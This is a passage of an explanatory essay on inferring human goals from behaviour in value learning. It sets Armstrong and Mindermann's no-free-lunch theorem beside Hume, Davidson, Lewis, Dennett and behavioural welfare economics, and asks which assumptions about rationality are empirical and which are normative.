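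Both problems get worse when a machine acts on the answer. Suppose an assistant finds a treatment that removes boredom and restlessness, and offers it to the person who watches television every evening. The person accepts, and from then on watches for sixteen hours a day, smiles a lot and says that life has never been better. Some observers would say that the treatment gave the person what they had always wanted, and others that it destroyed someone who wanted to exercise. Smiles and words like these normally help us decide, but we learned to trust them in people who had not had the treatment. A friend would probably never suggest such a treatment, but an assistant that searches for whatever scores highest on its estimate of the person's goals might, because nothing keeps that search within the situations where people's guesses agree.

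## Whether each restriction assumes the values it is meant to find

Before an assistant can serve someone's goals, it has to separate those goals from the person's mistakes. Every restriction so far makes this separation possible by saying in advance what a mistake looks like. For the person who watches television on 73 per cent of evenings with a rationality parameter of 4, behaviour fixes only a sum:

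d + b ≈ 0.25,

where d is their preference for television over exercise and b is the bonus from laziness. They prefer television by 0.25 if we assume no laziness, and exercise by 0.2 if we assume a bonus of 0.45.

A critic can therefore say that we haven't inferred anything about the person, because we only observed one number, assumed another and subtracted. Someone who thinks people ought to exercise more will probably find a large bonus plausible, and will conclude that this person wants to exercise. The general objection is that a restriction identifies goals only because it already specifies which behaviour counts as error, and that this specification is a judgement about what the person ought to have done.

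### From "observation cannot supply it" to "normative"

Armstrong and Mindermann connect the charge to David Hume, who argued that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without adding an assumption. In their version, the person's behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the missing assumption concerns the planner. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They add that we can't deduce these assumptions from observation alone.

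An assumption that one set of data can't supply may still be empirical, rather than a value judgement, if other data can supply it. Suppose your bathroom scale may be out by a few kilos, and you use it only to weigh yourself. Each reading is your weight plus the scale's error, and a thousand readings won't separate the two. But an assumption about the scale's error is still empirical, because you can check it by weighing a bag of sugar whose weight you know.

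The theorem also concerns only one set of data, the person's complete policy. That policy leaves out how their brain produces behaviour, what other people are like and how humans evolved. The theorem therefore proves that we need something from outside the policy, which could be a judgement or more facts.

The sign of the reward is harder to treat as a missing fact. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, every action and statement stays the same, and perhaps every event in the brain does too, so there is no obvious way to test which sign is right. Physicists could likewise swap the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge everywhere without changing any prediction, and they treat the choice as a convention. That convention is harmless because nobody is trying to maximize positive charge. But we do want an assistant to increase a person's reward, so the sign we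 choose greatly affects what it does.

The comparison with Hume also conflates what someone wants with whether anyone ought to provide it. What someone wants is a matter of psychology, and we can find it out without settling the second question. Two friends of a smoker might agree that the smoker craves a cigarette and also wants to quit, but disagree about whether to hand over the lighter. The reward function becomes an "ought" only if we add that a machine should serve it, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

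### Evidence from outside the record

One reply to the charge is that b is an ordinary quantity that psychologists could measure. Suppose a friend offers the person a lift to the gym, which removes the effort of getting there and so the whole bonus that laziness adds to television. If the person prefers television by 0.25 and isn't lazy, they will still watch television on 73 per cent of evenings. If they prefer exercise by 0.2 and laziness was adding 0.45 to television, the figure falls to 31 per cent. Both accounts fit the evenings without a lift equally well, but enough evenings with one would show which is wrong, whatever we think about exercise.

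Most assumptions about planners have testable consequences. Researchers can be wrong about how far ahead people look, how steeply they discount the future, or whether they plan the same way in different tasks, and experiments can help correct them. A critic who says these assumptions are only value judgements has to explain why experiments bear on them.

The experiment with the lift shows how much getting to the gym puts the person off, but not whether this is laziness. Someone who reasonably dislikes a cold half-hour journey would also stay at home on most evenings and accept a lift. In that case we would include that dislike in the reward function, as one of the person's reasons for staying in.

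In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong finds the same difficulty in anchoring, which nearly everyone agrees is a bias. He compares three situations. In the first, people hear an irrelevant number before they make an offer for some goods. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them first. The third is like the second, except that the buyers know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Suppose that a high number, a private compliment and a public compliment each raise the average offer by $5. Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the public compliment perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. The change in behaviour is the same each time, so the different judgements must come from our view of what people care about.

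He concludes that our idea of rationality consists largely of logic plus a theory of which differences between situations don't matter. Nobody thinks it inconsistent to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. A preference that changed with a random number would seem inconsistent, because the number is not a good reason to want different food.

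A commenter applied the same point to money pumps, which economists use to show that circular preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. But they might enjoy swapping, in which case they have paid for entertainment, as people do at the cinema.

A defender of the empirical reply can answer that we can also investigate what people care about. We could ask whether anyone would pay to hear a random number before shopping, and whether buyers change their offers when they learn how the number affected them. If nobody would pay and most buyers change their offers, it is very hard to maintain that they like being anchored. Armstrong similarly thinks that we regard ourselves as partly irrational because we sometimes regret a decision itself, and not only its outcome. This evidence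 supports calling anchoring a bias if we give people's considered reactions more weight than what they did at the time. Most of us would, but we can't derive that choice from the buyers' behaviour.

### What it is to have a goal

So far we have assumed that people have goals independently of how we interpret them, and that a restriction helps us find those goals. Some philosophers deny this independence. On their view, to have a goal is to be something we can interpret as roughly rational. The assumption that people are roughly rational is then part of what we mean by "goal", and someone who asks for evidence that people tend to pursue their goals has misunderstood the word.

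The American philosopher Donald Davidson based a version of this view on how we explain actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want the light on and believe the switch controls it. The belief and the desire explain the action because together they make it reasonable. If we could attribute any belief we liked, we could equally say the person wants darkness and thinks the switch turns lights off.

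To rule out such readings, Davidson relies on a principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means interpreting people so that their attitudes mostly fit together. Correspondence means taking them to respond to much the same world as we do, so that their beliefs are mostly true. Davidson thinks we couldn't begin to interpret anyone without charity, but even with it he expects more than one interpretation to remain acceptable.

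In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asks a question close to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain and what he would do in other circumstances. How do these facts determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean? Lewis starts with much more than a policy, but he still needs constraints to get from the physical facts to Karl's mind, and he takes them from common sense, which he regards as a general theory of persons.

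One of these constraints, the Rationalization Principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximising expected utility. Another is his own principle of charity, under which Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis foresees the complaint that this "ought" is only our opinion. He agrees, and asks whether we would do better to use an opinion we don't hold.

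Lewis then refines the principle so that Karl needn't share our actual beliefs and desires. There should be some common way of learning from evidence that would produce roughly our beliefs from our experiences and roughly Karl's from his. There should also be some common set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. Lewis says "roughly" because upbringing can also change beliefs and desires. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

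Lewis therefore admits that our values enter into the interpretation, but he answers the charge of circularity by separating the common-sense theory into a definition and an empirical claim. By definition, nothing counts as a person's beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to the theory. The empirical claim is that nearly all humans have something that conforms. The definition rules out discovering that humans have desires they always try to frustrate, but we could still discover that some creature has no desires at all.

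This gives the best available reason for rejecting the negated pair. If a state regularly leads someone away from television and towards exercise, it isn't a desire for television, however we label it. Describing the person as a minimiser who desires television therefore misuses the word "desire" rather than offering a rival account that fits the evidence.

The lazy person is a harder case, because we want to say that they desire exercise even though they keep watching television. Edward Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis can allow this, and that readers who think he requires perfect rationality have misread him. In later writings and letters, Lewis described common sense as a theory of "near-enough" rationality. This theory first distinguishes more rational from less rational behaviour, which he insisted was a descriptive distinction, and then predicts a modest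 amount of the more rational kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also thought he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't a unique being. We could then say that a state that usually gets people to the gym is a desire to exercise, even in someone who never goes.

However, "near-enough" is too vague for our calculation. We can tell which activity the person prefers if the bonus for laziness is at most 0.2, but not if it could be 0.5. The meaning of "desire" doesn't determine which limit to use. The psychologist Waldmann (2011), in *Neurath's ship*, makes a similar point about research on reasoning. He agrees that we need norms of rationality to describe reasoning at all, but thinks no specific norm is likely to describe accurately what people do. We might need to see people as roughly rational to see them as having goals, but it wouldn't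 follow that they are Boltzmann-rational.

Elliott also explains why Lewis needed constraints on the goals themselves. Let P be a probability distribution that represents how a person responds to evidence, and U a utility function. P and U fit the person if, after any evidence e, the person does whatever has the highest expected utility according to U and the updated probabilities P(· | e). Lewis accepted that many very different pairs of P and U would fit equally well, so he added what he called principles of humanity. These count against goals that we can't make sense of, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. The reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does would presumably fail on the same grounds.

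Elliott compares attributing beliefs and desires to putting numbers on temperatures. Some features of the scale reflect relations between the temperatures themselves, but we choose the unit and the zero point. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm anyone is, but if two utility functions both fit a person, an assistant may do very different things depending on which one we give it. The comparison therefore makes the principles of humanity look more harmless than they are.

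*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson) objects that what the principle of charity recommends depends on who applies it. Three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same woman, Karla, differently. If all three have followed the principle correctly, it hasn't determined what Karla wants.

Decision theory might let us infer someone's values without assuming them, because its rules are the same for every interpreter. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can deduce probabilities and utilities that represent them. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any such method will either leave the right interpretation undetermined, not apply to ordinary people, or need information that the interpreter can't have. The method also starts from preferences, and to know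 that Karla prefers tea to coffee is already to know something about her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only that she drinks tea.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. A compulsive thief, for example, may have such confused desires that several interpretations are equally good compromises. But Lewis refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann in effect gave such a proof for the constraint of fitting the behaviour, and they too recommend looking for more constraints. But Lewis called his view a credo and gave no argument that the missing constraints exist.

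Daniel Dennett connects goals with prediction more directly. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* quotes his account of the intentional stance, in which we decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this predicts a chess program's moves, we may describe the program as wanting to win. Dennett's account also contains an "ought", but we can check the prediction against the program's next move.

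Armstrong thinks value learning needs something different, which he calls a preference stance. We still divide the person into goals and rationality, but we do it to find goals we can satisfy. Two divisions that make the same predictions serve Dennett's purpose equally well, but they may give us opposite goals to satisfy. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict human behaviour perfectly and concludes that humans are fully rational, and he writes that "it would not be wrong."

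The comparison of values with computer files belongs with these views, since it treats both as real because they help us describe a complicated system. It also suggests where the difficult cases will be. When somebody deletes a file, the computer often leaves the data on the disk until it needs the space. The owner says the file is gone, and a forensic investigator says it is still there. They agree about every bit on the disk but use the word "file" for different purposes. A wish to exercise that never affects what a person does may be a similar case. A friend who wants to predict the person's evenings can ignore the wish, but a friend who wants to help probably shouldn't.

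### Choosing the assumption openly

Armstrong noticed that his arguments about the theorem often took the same course. He would say that nobody can deduce B without assuming A, and the other person would reply that A is obviously true, so B is true. Armstrong would then say that he was going to assume A anyway. He thinks that at that point they no longer disagree about anything that matters in practice. The other person, who is more of a moral realist, says that A is true because it agrees with our intuitions, while Armstrong, who is more of an anti-realist, says that we choose to accept A for that reason.

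He is right about assumptions that everyone accepts. A programmer who believes that people don't want to be stabbed will write the same code as one who has merely decided to assume it. The difference matters when people disagree. If I say A is true, you can ask for evidence and expect me to give A up if the evidence goes against it, but if I say I have chosen A, you can ask why my choice should apply to you.

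Armstrong shows how easily people can make such choices without noticing. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait from its users' feeds. Its programmers collect some examples and look at how people engage with them. They train a neural network to recognise the same pattern in other posts, label the clearest cases among its suggestions and train it again. After several rounds, they inspect the network, remove whatever looks like an error and check its decisions from time to time.

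This would be ordinary engineering for a network that recognises dogs. Clickbait, however, is roughly something that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The company's records contain the clicks but not what people ultimately want to see, so the programmers have to supply that each time they choose an example, label a post or decide that the network has made a mistake.

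Suppose the network starts to flag horoscopes. One programmer thinks nobody really wants to read horoscopes and leaves the network alone. Another reads hers every morning, so she reports a bug and changes the labels. Both versions of the network fit the record of clicks equally well. If the final version classifies 98 per cent of the posts in a test set correctly, it usually agrees with the programmers who labelled the test set, but we still don't know whether those programmers agree with the users.

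Armstrong doesn't object to this, because people's judgements about one another are similar enough for the detector to be useful. He wants programmers to realise what they are doing, so that they look for cases where users would judge differently. He also expects the detector to do badly on new kinds of post, because "what people really want to see" isn't a neat category like "dog". Each new format will need further corrections, and each correction will contain another judgement. The company could rely less on these judgements by asking users the next day which posts they were glad to have read, but it would then be assuming that the next day's opinion counts for more than the click.

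This matters more when the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. The advertisement may have made the buyers want the product, in which case buying it is rational. Or their goals may not have changed, and the advertisement made them act against those goals. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward function as putting them in a situation where their behaviour serves it very badly. We can't apply this definition until we have decided what the reward function is.

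They also point out that the definition has no natural baseline, so a machine that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding that person's goals. A machine that did its best to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. The more of our behaviour we classify as error, the more of it such a machine would have reason to overrule.

### The same dispute in welfare economics

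Economists have argued about this for much longer, because they judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. They traditionally infer people's preferences from their choices. Thoma (2020) notes that this method appeals to liberals, since the economist doesn't claim to know people's interests better than they do. The method has a problem when choices change for reasons that seem irrelevant, such as when a customer picks fruit or cake depending on which comes first on the counter.

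According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), economists commonly treat such departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences that people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In our terms, they add a known bias to an otherwise optimal planner and solve for the reward function.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a model they consider doubtful as both psychology and philosophy. If we could remove the effect of position from the customer's choice, we might find a clear preference for fruit, or we might find no preference at all because she decides what she wants only when she sees the counter.

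Their critique contains three claims that we can accept or reject separately. The first is that psychology gives us no reason to believe in purified preferences. The second is that we have little evidence of what those preferences are. The third is that policy should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy preferences they don't act on. Somebody could accept the third even if brain scans revealed a perfectly consistent set of preferences in everyone.

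*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could then look for a coherent version of the customer's attitudes without claiming that some part of her already holds it. This avoids the doubtful psychological claim, but always preferring fruit and always preferring cake are both coherent, so the economist still needs a reason to pick one.

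In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose a more radical solution. They define welfare by choice and don't attribute goals to people. Roughly, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This relation can't form a cycle as long as we can observe a choice from all the options together. Suppose fruit beats cake, cake beats yoghurt and yoghurt beats fruit. A customer offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because something that beats it would always be available. But she has to choose one, so one of the three claims must be false. Bernheim and Rangel show that any criterion that makes finer distinctions must sometimes overrule the person's choices.

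*Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends this approach because it requires no assumptions about underlying objectives that we might be unable to verify. This is an attractive response to the no-free-lunch theorem, since we can't misidentify a reward function if we don't try to infer one. Bernheim contrasts it with inferring well-being from choices and with measuring it directly, and he thinks both have serious conceptual difficulties.

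The criterion ranks one option above another only when a person's choices between them don't conflict, and it then ranks the habitual choice higher. It ranks neither fruit nor cake higher for the customer, and neither television nor exercise higher for someone who exercises on 27 per cent of evenings. For someone who watches television every evening, it ranks television higher, however often they say they wish they were exercising.

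We could improve matters by leaving out clearly mistaken choices, such as when somebody with a nut allergy orders a dish without knowing it contains nuts. That case is easy because the mistake comes from a false belief, which we can check. To leave out lazy choices as well, we need to know which choices are lazy. The rule that we should never overrule a choice is also a view about how to treat people, and though it is respectable and has a long history in liberal politics, no experiment could establish it.

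### Telling a prediction from a relabelling

We can examine any restriction by comparing the predictions of an account of the person that it accepts with those of one that it excludes. The two might predict different behaviour in a new situation, different brain processes or different testimony, including what the person would say after learning more. If so, the restriction makes a claim we can test. If the accounts differ only in whether they classify something as a preference or a mistake, we can't use evidence to choose between them.

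The lift to the gym passes this test when we use it to distinguish someone who prefers television from someone whom the journey puts off. To distinguish a lazy person from one who reasonably dislikes the journey, we could look for real differences, such as whether they pay on Sunday for a class on Thursday and regret missing it. But if the person pays on Sunday and still stays at home on Thursday, we could say either that they were too lazy to carry out their plan or that they were too optimistic on Sunday and more sensible on Thursday. If both accounts predict everything the person does and says, the remaining question is whether an assistant should follow the choice the person made on Sunday or the one they made on Thursday.

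The test also works on parts of a method. The commenter who argued with Armstrong about the knife and the sandwich sketched a score for planner-reward pairs. A pair scores well if it predicts what the person does, and if its reward function gives high values to actions the person takes and low values to actions they avoid. It loses points for complexity. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the predictions the same and barely changes the complexity, but it flips the sign of every action's value. The score therefore picks out the right sign only because the commenter included a term that favors it.

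That term is sensible, but it can go wrong. Another reader asked what would happen if our actions, in some way we don't yet understand, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine using the score might infer that we wanted that future.

The table applies the test to the main restrictions.

| Restriction | What evidence can support | What judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
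| Simplicity | That simpler accounts predict new behaviour better | Which description language to use, and whether to act on a pair or its negative |
| Competence | How often people achieve goals that we know they have | Whether a person who keeps failing wants to fail |
| Fixed model of choice | The model's predictions in new conditions, and the sizes of biases in experiments | Whether a stable tendency is a bias or a taste |
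| Near-optimality | How far people fall short when we know their goals | How large a shortfall to allow when we don't |
| Known rewards | Whether people plan in the same way in old and new tasks | Whether the rewards we call known are what the person wants |
| Resemblance to human cognition | Timing, brain activity and how estimates change with experience | Which processes express the person's own values, and the sign of the reward |
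| Shared priors | Whether observers agree, and whether their forecasts succeed | Whose expectations to use when people differ |

Somebody has to specify the known rewards, although this may look like the most empirical entry because a method that has them can learn even from demonstrators who always head the wrong way. The programmer of a simulation can specify them. For the hundred evenings when a person supposedly wanted to exercise, we would probably rely on what the person told us, which requires a view about when to believe them.

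With shared priors, we can at least find out what people assume about each other. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports an experiment in which observers who judged other people's choices didn't expect those people to maximise utility perfectly. An assistant could copy that expectation quite accurately, but that doesn't settle whether it should, even when agreement is wide. Four of the five programmers on the clickbait team might agree that nobody really wants horoscopes, while the fifth disagrees and is right about the users.
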